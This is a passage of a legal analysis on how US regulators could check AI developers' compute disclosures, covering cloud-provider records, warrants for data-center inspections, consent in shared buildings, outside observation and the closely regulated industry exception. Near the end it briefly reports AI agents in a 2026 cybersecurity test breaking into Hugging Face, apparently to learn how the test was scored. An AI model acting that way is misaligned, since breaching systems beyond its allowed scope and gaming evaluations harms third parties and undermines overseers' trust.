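A developer that rents chips from Amazon's ordinary cloud business is plainly using a public service. If Amazon builds a separate campus for that developer, a court could still find that Amazon sells computing to the public and that the campus is just a very large order. The argument that a provider serves the public is weaker for a company formed to build one cluster for one tenant. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal trial court held that a company did not serve the public when it gave a contractor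 access to its internal email system. A landlord that supplies only the building, cooling and electricity for a developer's own chips is probably not offering a computing service at all.

If the act did not apply, an agency could use an ordinary subpoena and would get invoices and telemetry much more easily. The developer might respond that the cluster also provides an "electronic communication service", because its users send messages through it. The rules on compelled disclosure cover those services even when they are private. The outcome could depend on the contract, so the agency should first ask who owns the chips, who operates them and whether the operator has other customers.

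### Reporting usage and opening encrypted files

Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article, that the government can require providers to report usage figures but not to open customers' encrypted data. The article is about the Constitution and predates *Chatrie*.

For usage figures, Lu relies on the third-party doctrine and *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Lu thinks the time of a training run and the amount of computing it used would qualify. Asking a provider whether a customer's model could help hackers would be different, because the answer requires a judgment the provider may be unable to make.

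This distinction is sound, so an agency should ask for chip-hours, which a provider can read from its meters, and convert them into operations itself. Lu also warns that usage figures are a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. That seriously limits what such reports can achieve, but not when the agency is checking whether a model passed 10^26 operations. The larger gap in the argument is the Stored Communications Act, which can block reports that the Constitution allows.

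Encryption can prevent the cloud provider, as well as the government, from reading a customer's data. Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold their own encryption keys. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware isolates data while the chip processes it, so that the cloud operator can't read it. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked container, in which courts have long recognized an expectation of privacy.

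The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu answers that a secret key excludes outsiders in a way that a foreign language does not. After *Chatrie*, the developer may not need to win that argument, since the majority's comparison covers stored documents whether or not the user encrypts them. But constitutional protection for a file doesn't stop an agency from subpoenaing it from the developer. Encryption doesn't hide from the cloud provider how many chips a customer reserved or how much power those chips used.

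A provider's contract could weaken the customer's privacy claim. Lu writes that courts disagree on whether accepting terms of service amounts to consent to a search. One judge held that a user had consented to Microsoft scanning OneDrive folders. Other courts have held that users keep their expectation of privacy even if the provider reserves a right of access. The big providers' standard terms leave customers in control of their data, and a frontier developer can negotiate stricter terms.

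### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but it applies if the company acts as the government's agent. Lu argues that a provider could become an agent if a law ordered it to inspect customers' training runs. To decide whether a company is an agent, some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and whether the company meant to help the government, while others ask whether the government compelled the search.

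Most of the cases on when a company acts as a government agent involve images of child sexual abuse. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files for such images, because the law required it to report the images it found but not to look for them. By that reasoning, a provider that meters chips for billing and then hands over the readings is not a government agent, but one that reads customers' code because a statute requires it to probably is.

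Lu's argument is much weaker for usage figures than for content. In *Miller*, a federal law required the banks to keep copies of checks. The Court said depositors would have no Fourth Amendment claim even if the banks had acted solely as government agents in recording the information. A law requiring providers to keep chip-hour records for five years would therefore probably not make the record-keeping a search.

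Even when a provider acts as the government's agent, its search can be lawful if it is reasonable. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railroads gave their crews under federal rules, and upheld the tests without requiring warrants. The government had a strong safety reason for those tests. It would have a harder time justifying a rule that made providers read every customer's code to find a few large training runs, because meter readings could identify most of those runs.

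### Could government order a provider to build a decryption tool?

If a provider can't read a customer's data, a law could order it to write software that makes the data readable. Lu argues that this would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment generally forbids. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, including encryption code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Lu adds that a provider that promises privacy would have to contradict its own message. A court that accepted these arguments would uphold the order only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and Lu thinks an order to create a way into every customer's data would fail that test.

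This is the least certain part of the argument. *Junger* concerned limits on publishing code, but a decryption order would require a company to build a tool that the public might never see. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled it. Since 1994, Congress has required phone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can wiretap them, although a company doesn't have to decrypt messages if it lacks the key.

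An agency checking compute can avoid this dispute by asking the developer, which has the keys, for a readable training log and comparing it with the provider's meter readings. Heim and colleagues also think that, with more research, confidential computing could let customers prove facts about a training run without revealing their code or data.

### When the developer owns the data center

All of this depends on the provider and the developer being separate companies. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies run their own data centers, citing Meta as one that mostly supplies its own computing power. Google both rents chips to other developers and trains its own models.

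The law is simpler when a developer uses its own chips. The company has no outside customer whose records the Stored Communications Act would protect, and the agency can demand its telemetry with an ordinary subpoena. But the evidence is less reliable, because the company that wants to stay below the threshold also runs the systems that record its compute use. Any internal bills are charges between departments, so no outside company loses money if they are too low.

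The agency can still compare the developer's account with the chip maker's sales records and the utility's bills, but those records don't show which jobs the chips ran. If the developer has falsified its logs and telemetry consistently, the agency would have to look for evidence in the machines.

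## When do inspectors need a warrant to enter a data center?

Inspectors need a warrant to enter the locked parts of a data center unless the operator consents, there is an emergency, or the business belongs to a closely regulated industry. A judge can issue this warrant without evidence of a violation if the agency chose the building under a neutral inspection plan. But a statute has to authorize the inspection, and none of the three state AI laws does. Officials can look at the building from a public road or take ordinary photographs from the air without a warrant, but they would learn little about a training run that way.

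### How the warrant rule came to cover businesses

The modern rule began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). During a routine annual inspection, a building's manager told a San Francisco housing inspector that a tenant was living in ground-floor space. The inspector said the building's permit didn't allow this. Inspectors came three times without a warrant, and the tenant refused to let them in each time. The city charged the tenant with a crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

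The Court held that the tenant had a right to insist on a warrant. Without one, an occupant can't tell whether the law requires an inspection of those premises, how far the inspector may search, or whether the inspector has any authority. The occupant can find out only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. But the Court also made the warrant fairly easy to get, because a city doesn't have to suspect a violation in a particular apartment. It can rely on reasonable standards for inspecting a whole area, such as the type of building or the time since the last inspection.

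On the same day, the Court applied this rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). The owner of a locked warehouse had refused entry to a fire inspector during a citywide inspection, and was convicted and given a suspended $100 fine. The Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that a company can have a judge review a subpoena for its papers before it faces a penalty, so it should have at least as much protection when an official wants to enter its premises.

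Justice Clark, dissenting in both cases, predicted that judges would rubber-stamp the new warrants and that more people would refuse entry. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had turned inspectors away in 2,540 of 16,171 cases. Data center operators have more secrets than most householders, so they might refuse more often. But a state has far fewer large data centers than homes, so its agency could realistically seek a warrant for each one.

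In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the Fourth Amendment gave a company the right to refuse entry to a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The law at issue let inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enter almost any workplace in the country. One of them arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and told its president, Bill Barlow, that no one had complained but the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused entry without a warrant.

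The government argued that a warrant requirement would ruin surprise inspections, because an employer could fix or hide violations while the inspector went to court. The Court answered that most businesses would consent, and that the agency could ask a judge for a warrant without telling the business (an *ex parte* warrant) and return unannounced. OSHA later changed its rules to let inspectors sometimes get a warrant before their first visit.

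The dissenters in *Barlow's* doubted that a warrant was worth much if the agency could get one without suspecting a violation. The majority valued it because inspectors in the field would no longer decide whom to search and when. A judge would confirm that a statute allowed the inspection and that the agency had followed its own plan, and the owner would learn the limits of the search when the inspector arrived.

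### What an application to inspect a data center would have to show

The agency would first have to point to a law that authorizes the inspection. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act authorizes federal inspections for national defense. California has a general procedure for inspection warrants, but it covers only inspections that another law requires or authorizes, in fields such as building, fire, safety and labor. SB 53 doesn't authorize inspections, so the state's attorney general couldn't use that procedure to count chips.

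If a law let an agency inspect data centers to check compute disclosures, the agency could support a warrant application under *Barlow's* with either specific evidence of a violation or a neutral inspection plan.

| | Specific evidence | Neutral plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agency shows | Facts suggesting that a compute disclosure connected to this building is false | A written rule for choosing buildings, and proof that this building meets it |
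| Example | Power readings that stay high after the date when the developer says training ended | A random draw from all data centers in the state with more than 10 megawatts of AI chips |
| Likely scope | The halls and equipment that the evidence concerns | The same checks at every site, such as a chip count |
| Main difficulty | The agency often lacks this evidence before it has seen the site | The agency needs a list of sites and can't single out a suspect |

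In the worked case, the developer says that training took only 23 of the 35 days for which it rented 100,000 H100s. To apply for a warrant based on specific evidence, the agency could attach the invoices, the utility's hourly readings and an engineer's sworn statement that the run continued until day 35. It would also have to explain why it believes the training used the chips in this building. Under *Barlow's*, the evidence can be weaker than a criminal warrant requires, but the decision didn't define how much is enough. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a complaint about one part of a workplace justifies inspecting all of it, so the warrant might cover only the halls that held the 100,000 chips.

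A warrant application based on a neutral inspection plan should include the plan. In *Barlow's*, the government stated in its application only that the visit was part of "an inspection program designed to assure compliance with the Act". The Court pointed out that the government had not described the program or explained why Barlow's shop fell within it. An agency inspecting data centers could attach its selection rule, the date and result of the random draw, and the date of the site's last inspection. Under such a rule, the developer's politics or disputes with the governor would not affect which site is chosen.

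The application also has to describe any records the inspectors want to read. The order in *Barlow's* covered "records, files, papers, processes, controls and facilities" that bore on workplace safety, and the Court warned that the limits of a document search need particular care. A warrant to count chips and read their identifiers therefore wouldn't let an inspector open the training logs. The agency could ask the judge to add the scheduler records for named chips and dates, or it could subpoena those records and use the warrant only for the hardware.

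### The Los Angeles hotel registry case

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room number, dates of stay and method of payment, and to keep the records on the premises for 90 days. Any police officer could demand to see them. A hotel operator who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and police could arrest the operator on the spot.

In 2003, a group of motel owners and a lodging association sued Los Angeles over an ordinance that authorized police searches. They brought a *facial challenge*, which attacks a law itself rather than one use of it. The city argued that a facial challenge to a search law can never succeed because some searches will always be legal, such as when the police have a warrant or the owner agrees. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court majority rejected that argument. It reasoned that the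 police don't need the ordinance for those searches, so a court should consider only the searches that depend on it.

The Court then struck down the inspection clause by 5 votes to 4. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a hotel owner must have an opportunity for *precompliance review*, in which a neutral decision maker examines the officer's demand before the owner faces a penalty for refusing. Without it, even after the police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found no violation, the owner could refuse another search only by risking arrest.

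The majority thought this protection would put little burden on the police. An officer could issue a subpoena on the spot by filling in a simple form, without probable cause. Most owners would comply, and one who objected could ask an administrative law judge to cancel the subpoena. If the officer reasonably suspected that the owner would alter the registry before the hearing, the officer could guard it until then. The police could also get an *ex parte* warrant and arrive unannounced. The duty to keep the registry wasn't at issue and remained in force.

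Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought the ordinance was reasonable because it let officers see only a single business record and did not let them enter any private part of the hotel. Scalia argued that a dishonest owner could demand a hearing to gain time to write false entries. He called guarding the registry "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland", because it protected owners from a quick look at a book by letting the police seize it. Scalia also considered hotels closely regulated, which the majority denied.

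Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected to striking down the whole clause. He gave five examples of lawful uses, including one in which the police have a search warrant and the operator hides the registry. A court could have forbidden harassing searches and left the clause in force for other searches.

People disagreed about how much the decision changed. The Los Angeles city attorney called it a "narrow ruling", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). The law professor Rory Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* (2015), thought it stated a clear rule for almost every government inspection program. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Court's requirement is very small but applies to nearly every administrative search.

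### Can a law fine a developer for refusing entry?

A law can fine a developer for refusing entry if the fine applies only after a judge has issued a warrant. Suppose a statute lets inspectors enter any data center "at reasonable times" and fines an operator $100,000 for each day it keeps them out. If the fine starts when a guard turns the inspectors away, before a judge has issued a warrant, the statute has the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance. The operator could bring a facial challenge, and a win could block the clause at every site in the state.

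*See* is stricter than *Patel* about entering a data center, because *Patel* was only about hotel records. Under *See*, the government can compel entry to the private parts of a business only through a warrant procedure. The Court suggested in *Barlow's* that an alternative might be enough, when it referred to a warrant "or its equivalent". A prompt hearing before an administrative law judge might count as an equivalent, but a legislature can avoid the risk that it doesn't by requiring a warrant, which is easy to get.

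Courts sometimes uphold a statute that doesn't mention judicial review by interpreting it to allow that review. Texas law lets the state's attorney general demand that a company immediately open its records, and makes refusal a crime. In 2024 a federal trial court struck the law down under *Patel* after Spirit AeroSystems, a Boeing supplier, challenged it. The Texas Supreme Court then interpreted the law, in another case, as allowing a company to seek a judge's protection before it complies, and a federal appeals court reversed the trial court's ruling in June 2025. Courts might interpret a state's AI inspection law the same way, but inspectors could wait a year or more for the ruling.

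Scalia's worry about false entries is more serious for training logs than for a paper registry. A developer could alter or delete a log remotely, even while an inspector stood next to the server. The closest equivalent to guarding the registry would be to copy the logs and seal the copy until a judge has ruled. Copying is arguably a seizure, so the agency would be safer asking for an *ex parte* warrant that covers it.

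The chips are much harder to hide. Operators usually put eight H100s in a server that weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers holding 100,000 chips would weigh more than 1,600 tonnes. An agency counting chips therefore loses little by asking to enter first and getting a warrant a few days later if the operator refuses.

### When an inspection becomes a criminal search

An agency can't use an administrative warrant as an easier-to-get substitute for a criminal one. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, for an administrative warrant to search a business, including its locked rooms, for people in the country illegally. ICE also wanted to investigate whether the business had a practice of employing them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused the request in *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (S.D. Tex. 2025).

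Edison gave three reasons. The search was "inherently criminal", because the owners could face criminal penalties for employing unauthorized workers. Federal rules already provide a different warrant, based on probable cause, for finding and seizing people. And the application wasn't limited to the employees ICE had identified, so it resembled the general warrants the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent.

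ICE had relied on *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*, a 1981 federal appeals court decision that allowed this kind of warrant. Inside Privacy explains that the court didn't consider the search criminal because employers then faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers. Congress created penalties in 1986. After Edison's ruling, the government took a nearly identical application to another judge, who sent it back to Edison. Bruce Buchanan writes in *Understanding ICE Warrants* that Edison refused again and criticized the government for forum-shopping.

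ICE also uses the term "administrative warrant" for forms that its own officers sign without a judge's review. Greenberg Traurig's *A Workplace Hypothetical* notes that these forms do not let agents into the private areas of a workplace without the employer's consent. A form signed only by the head of a state AI office would not let inspectors into the private areas of a data center without consent either.

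Edison's first reason can't be right in its broadest form. In *Camara*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that cities enforce fire, health and housing codes through criminal charges, but still held that reasonable standards for inspecting an area can supply probable cause for a warrant, even without evidence of a violation in the particular building. If the mere possibility of a criminal penalty required a criminal warrant, few inspection programs would survive. The other two reasons are stronger, but neither would be an obstacle for an agency that wanted to count chips in a named building. The Edison decision also doesn't bind other courts.

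An inspection to check whether a developer owes California a transparency report would not be a criminal investigation, because violations of SB 53 lead only to civil penalties. A federal agency faces a greater risk that its inspection will be treated as one. If Commerce already believed that an engineer had lied to it about a training run, and entered the data center mainly to find proof, a judge could reasonably call that a criminal investigation.

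Inspectors may also find evidence of a crime by accident. According to Justia's summary of *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that officials who enter a burned building under an administrative warrant can use the evidence of arson they find. Once they have probable cause to suspect arson and want to search further for a prosecution, they need a criminal warrant. So an inspector who noticed edited scheduler logs while checking a site's chips against its inventory could report them, but should not search employees' desks to find out who edited them without a criminal warrant.

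Courts also consider why an inspection began. Reason's *Police used a truck inspection to search for drugs* (2026) describes a July 2026 federal appeals court ruling against police who stopped a truck because of a drug tip and then presented the search as a routine inspection. An agency with a tip about a developer should disclose the tip in its warrant application. If it instead claims to have picked the building at random, a court may exclude the evidence.

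### Chemical plants as a working model

Congress has already passed an inspection law for sites with many trade secrets, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. It sets out how international inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States to check what companies have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997. The Bureau of Industry and Security accompanies the inspectors at these plants. The same bureau would have run the compute reporting system that Commerce proposed in 2024.

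The government first gives written notice to the owner and to whoever is in charge of the site, explaining why it chose the site. It must then ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason or none. If the owner consents, the government doesn't need a warrant.

If the owner refuses a *routine* inspection, the government asks a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the treaty covers the site and that the inspection will stay within the treaty's limits. The judge normally hears only from the government and must issue the warrant promptly if the affidavit is complete. This procedure codifies the neutral-plan route from *Barlow's*.

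The treaty also allows *challenge* inspections, in which one country accuses another of breaking the rules at a particular place. If the owner refuses the inspection, the act requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. *Barlow's* would probably have allowed an administrative warrant based on specific evidence, so Congress gave owners more protection than the Constitution seems to require. The stricter requirement makes sense for chemical weapons because making them is a serious crime, but it would be a poor fit for a compute threshold that carries only civil penalties, since the agency would have to meet the strictest standard exactly when it had reason to doubt a disclosure.

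The act generally keeps inspectors away from research, pricing, personnel and financial data. A data center law could protect model weights and training data in the same way, since an inspector doesn't need them to count chips. The act also bars the government from requiring companies to waive their constitutional rights on this subject as a condition of a federal contract. Without a similar clause, an agency that buys AI services could write consent to inspections into its contracts.

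The comparison with data centers has limits. Inspectors can tell much of what a chemical plant can make from its tanks and pipes, but racks of chips look the same whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Chemical inspectors also start from declarations that the treaty requires companies to file, but the state AI laws require no comparable declarations.

### Who can consent in a shared building?

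Many data centers house equipment that belongs to several companies, and one company generally can't consent for another. In *Camara*, the manager could let the inspector into the public part of the building, but the city didn't claim that the manager's consent covered the tenant's rooms. The Supreme Court had already held that a landlord can't consent to a search of a tenant's house, nor a hotel clerk to a search of a guest's room. The person who consents needs real control over the space, and a landlord's right to enter for repairs is not enough.

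| Arrangement | Who can probably consent to a chip count | Who can probably consent to reading the training logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer owns the building and the chips | Developer | Developer |
| A cloud provider owns both and rents computing to a developer | Cloud provider | Developer |
| A developer keeps its own chips in a locked hall that it leases | Developer | Developer |
| A cloud provider leases the hall from a landlord and rents computing to a developer | Cloud provider | Developer |

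In the worked case, shown in the second row, the cloud provider owns the 100,000 H100s and its technicians walk through the halls every day to replace broken parts, so it can let an inspector count the chips. It can't consent to a search of files that the developer stores there, and the Stored Communications Act would often forbid it to hand over records about the developer's use. If the provider builds a campus for one developer and promises it by contract sole control over who enters, a court might decide that only the developer can admit inspectors, even to count chips.

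A warrant removes the need for consent, but it should identify the halls to be inspected and the companies that control them. In a building with ten tenants, evidence about one developer does not justify opening the other nine companies' locked cages. A neutral inspection plan could cover the whole building, but the agency would have to request that scope in its application and should expect objections from tenants whose machines have nothing to do with AI.

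Employees are free to report what they see at work, and the Court said in *Barlow's* that the government may use their reports. But it also held that a business doesn't open its private areas to inspectors by letting employees into them. If a technician reports that a hall contains 20,000 undeclared chips, the agency can put that in an affidavit, but it still needs a warrant to enter the hall.

### What officials can observe from outside

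Government inspectors don't need a warrant to look at anything that the public can see. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused the Environmental Protection Agency a second inspection of a 2,000-acre plant in Michigan. Instead of seeking a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the plant as low as 1,200 feet and took pictures with a standard mapping camera. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that this was not a search, even though the plant's equipment was hidden from anyone on the ground.

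An agency could photograph a data center in the same way and count the cooling units, transformers and backup generators. The count would give a rough upper limit on the building's power use, and therefore on the number of chips it can run. The Court warned that using advanced equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites, might require a warrant. Anyone can now buy detailed satellite images, so that warning probably no longer applies to ordinary ones.

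It is harder to say whether inspectors need a warrant to measure a data center's heat from outside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house from across the street to see whether someone was growing marijuana under hot lamps. The Court held, by 5 to 4, that this was a search because the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

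Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system releases outdoors, so a thermal camera could help an agency estimate whether the 130-megawatt cluster in the worked case was running. The agency probably would not need a warrant to use one, but the Supreme Court has not decided this question for businesses. In *Kyllo*, the Court relied heavily on the special privacy of the home, and in *Dow* it stressed that an industrial plant has less protection. The camera would also be detecting heat that had already left the building.

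Electricity records would usually give better evidence with less legal risk. The agents in *Kyllo* also used the suspect's electricity bills, and the Court did not question that. Detailed readings may get more protection than bills. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that an Illinois city searched homes when its electric utility recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the pattern shows when people are at home and what they are doing. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't collecting the data for prosecutions. A data center's readings show when machines are busy, so the privacy interest is weaker, and an agency can subpoena the readings from the utility.

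An agency that wanted power figures for one hall would need its own meter if the utility's readings covered the whole building. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they attached a tracking device to a car to follow its movements. By the same reasoning, an official who clamped a sensor onto the operator's power cable would need consent or a warrant, even if the cable ran outside the building.

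## Could frontier AI count as a closely regulated industry?

A court today would probably not treat frontier AI as a closely regulated industry. Officials may inspect businesses in these heavily supervised industries without a warrant or precompliance review if the inspection law meets three conditions. Frontier AI's serious risks help the government's case, but no US agency routinely inspects AI developers, and the first state law on frontier models took effect only in January 2026. Even if a court did treat the industry as closely regulated, the government would gain little for counting chips, because a warrant is easy to get and chips are hard to hide. Closely regulated status would matter more for a law requiring data centers to send the government continuous readings from their machines. A 2025 ruling on lobster boats suggests that courts might uphold such a law if they first accepted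 that the industry was closely regulated.

### From liquor to junkyards

The exception for closely regulated industries began with *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Federal agents suspected a New York caterer of illegally refilling liquor bottles. The caterer's president refused to open a locked storeroom without a warrant, so an agent broke the lock and took some bottles. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, because officials had been inspecting them since colonial times. But the search was illegal because Congress had only made refusal an offense with a $500 fine and had not authorized agents to break in.

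The government won two years later in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A Treasury agent asked a New Mexico pawnshop owner, who had a federal license to sell sporting weapons, to open a locked gun storeroom. The owner asked about a warrant, then unlocked the door after the agent showed him the inspection clause. The agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search even though federal gun control had a much shorter history than liquor control, reasoning that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspections come with it.

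The Court also explained in *Biswell* why it had required a warrant for the Seattle warehouse in *See*. A building-code violation is hard to hide or fix quickly, so an inspector loses little by returning later with a warrant. Guns are easy to move, so the Court thought inspections had to be unannounced and perhaps frequent.

*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) is the most helpful of these cases for anyone who wants to inspect a new industry. The president of a Wisconsin stone company stopped a federal inspector who had come to check whether the company had fixed earlier safety violations. The company argued that federal regulation of quarries, which began only in 1966, was too recent. The Court answered that if age were the only test, officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant, however carefully Congress designed the program. It gave more weight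 to the mine safety law's detailed standards and regular inspections, at least four a year for underground mines and two for surface mines.

The law in *Dewey* also did not let inspectors force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order, and the owner could raise objections there.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard and asked for its license and its record of the cars it had bought. The owner had neither. The officers then checked the cars in the yard and found stolen ones. The Court upheld the search by 6 votes to 3. It treated junkyards as a new branch of the secondhand trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. It also set out three conditions for a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business:

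1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

New York met the second condition because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly. To meet the third, a law has to tell owners that inspections will happen and limit officials' choices about time, place and scope. New York's law allowed inspections only during business hours, and only of the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered.

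Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the state's rules mostly required junkyards to register, pay a fee and keep records. He thought that if such rules were enough to make a business closely regulated, few businesses would fall outside the category.

### Why the Court left out hotels

In *Patel* (2015), Los Angeles argued that hotels were closely regulated, so police could check their guest records without precompliance review. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It said that in 45 years it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Each posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The Court reasoned that running a hotel is not intrinsically dangerous, even though criminals can use hotels, as they can use almost any business.

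The majority also found the city's list of hotel regulations insufficient. Hotels had to hold a license, collect taxes, post their rates and change the linen between guests. The Court compared these duties to minimum wage rules, which apply to too many businesses to set any one apart. It also rejected the historical support for the city's position, because old laws required innkeepers to take in travelers but did not expose inns to searches. And the Court said Los Angeles had wisely not argued that the registry ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. A legislature that wants warrantless inspections therefore needs to point to more than the law authorizing them.

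Justice Scalia disagreed, arguing that the test was whether people who enter a business expect close supervision, and that the danger of the business was irrelevant. He thought courts should consider how long and how thoroughly government has regulated the business, and whether other places do the same. He noted that the Court had found only one business not to be closely regulated, the one in *Barlow's*. Lower courts had meanwhile treated pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers as closely regulated.

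The two sides also disagreed about *Burger*'s second condition. The majority wrote that even if hotels were closely regulated, warrantless searches were unnecessary because police could get a warrant without notifying the hotel and still arrive by surprise. Scalia objected that officials could have done the same in all four earlier cases, and that the majority had therefore implicitly overruled them. The objection is a good one, and the majority did not really answer it. Any government lawyer who relies on *Burger* now has to explain why a warrant obtained without notice would not work.

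### How lower courts have used the exception since 2015

In Little's view, *Patel* narrowed the exception, but lower courts have not treated it as a turning point. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected a massage parlor owner's challenge to warrantless inspections, which relied on the argument that *Patel* had changed the law. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a rule that commercial trucks must carry devices that record driving time. New York's highest court reached the same result under the state constitution. According to the Insurance Journal (2023), the New York court thought that truck owners had a reduced expectation of privacy and that the devices captured limited data without anyone physically searching a truck.

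Courts have also ruled against governments. Kansas inspects dog kennels under a licensing law, and a couple who train bird dogs at home sued over the warrantless visits. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit reversed the dismissal of their Fourth Amendment claim and sent the case back. It expected the state to prove that only warrantless inspections could enforce the law effectively. This test is harder for the government to meet than the one many earlier courts applied, and a data center operator would cite it.

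The closest case to AI telemetry is *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), in which the First Circuit upheld a Maine rule requiring lobster fishermen with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker that records the boat's position once a minute. The tracker has to stay on whenever the boat is in the water, even when it is docked or the owner is using it for pleasure. The tracking is meant to help the state manage lobster stocks and to protect North Atlantic right whales, which get tangled in fishing lines.

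Thompson argued that round-the-clock tracking was not "necessary" under *Burger*, because the state could instead track boats only while they were fishing, or record their positions less often. The court replied that the state must show that it needs to search without a warrant, but doesn't have to choose the least intrusive method. Thompson's alternatives would also have been warrantless searches. The court accepted Maine's explanation that letting fishermen switch the trackers off, or report their own positions, could distort the data.

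Under *Burger*'s third condition, the First Circuit saw points both for and against the constant tracking. The tracking tested the limits on how long a search can last. But a warrant is meant to keep officials from abusing their discretion over whom to search, and the trackers left them no such discretion because every boat was treated alike. The trackers also sent only times and positions and did not let anyone search the boats.

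This is a strong precedent for telemetry, but it leaves a large gap because the lobstermen had conceded in the trial court that lobstering was closely regulated. The appeals court would not let Thompson withdraw that concession. Maine had conceded that tracking was a search. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) told the Supreme Court that the ruling was based on those concessions. *Thompson* therefore helps a government only after it has shown by other means that its industry is closely regulated.

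Maine waived its right to respond to Thompson's petition, No. 25-1105, in May 2026, but the Supreme Court requested a response in June, according to the docket in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026). The Court denied the petition on October 5, as ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports, and about 1,200 Maine fishermen now have to carry trackers. The Court had decided *Chatrie*, on phone location data, in June and could have told the First Circuit to reconsider *Thompson* in light of that ruling, but it did not. Still, a denial leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it.

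By contrast, the Fifth Circuit set aside a similar federal rule for charter fishing boats in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023) because Congress had not authorized the tracking. The court did not need to decide the Fourth Amendment question, but it doubted that the exception covered charter fishing. A state would therefore have a weaker case for requiring telemetry from data centers in Texas than in New England.

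Another pending case may be more relevant to new industries. New York City makes ride-hailing companies report the time, driver and location of every trip. Wheely, a chauffeur service, sued, and a federal trial judge ruled for the city on April 10, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Wheely's appeal, says the judge found the industry closely regulated because the city's rules covered virtually every part of the business. Those rules include bonds, driver contracts, vehicle inspections and background checks on owners. The judge also cited the roughly ten years that the reporting rules had been in force.

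The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that many of these rules apply to any licensed business, and that a decade is far too short to establish a tradition. Its *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) last listed the appeal as pending in the Second Circuit. If Wheely loses, governments will have an appeals court decision suggesting that dense regulation can make up for a short history. New York's AI office would benefit directly, because the Second Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in that state.

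### The argument over AI developers

The government's best argument would start with danger. The state laws exist to prevent catastrophic incidents, which are far more serious than the harms junkyards cause. An operator could answer, as hotels did, that any harm comes from customers who misuse an ordinary service. That answer weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported the next month that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Because no criminal customer was involved, the incident looks more like a mining accident than a crime in a hotel room.

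The government would then use *Dewey* to answer the point about age. The Court's remark about nuclear power fits frontier AI well, which is also a new industry that could do enormous harm. The remark was not essential to the decision, since quarries were not new, but lower courts take such comments seriously. The government could add that the three state laws together will soon require large developers to register, report serious incidents and pay for audits, so a company that trains a frontier model after that should expect official scrutiny.

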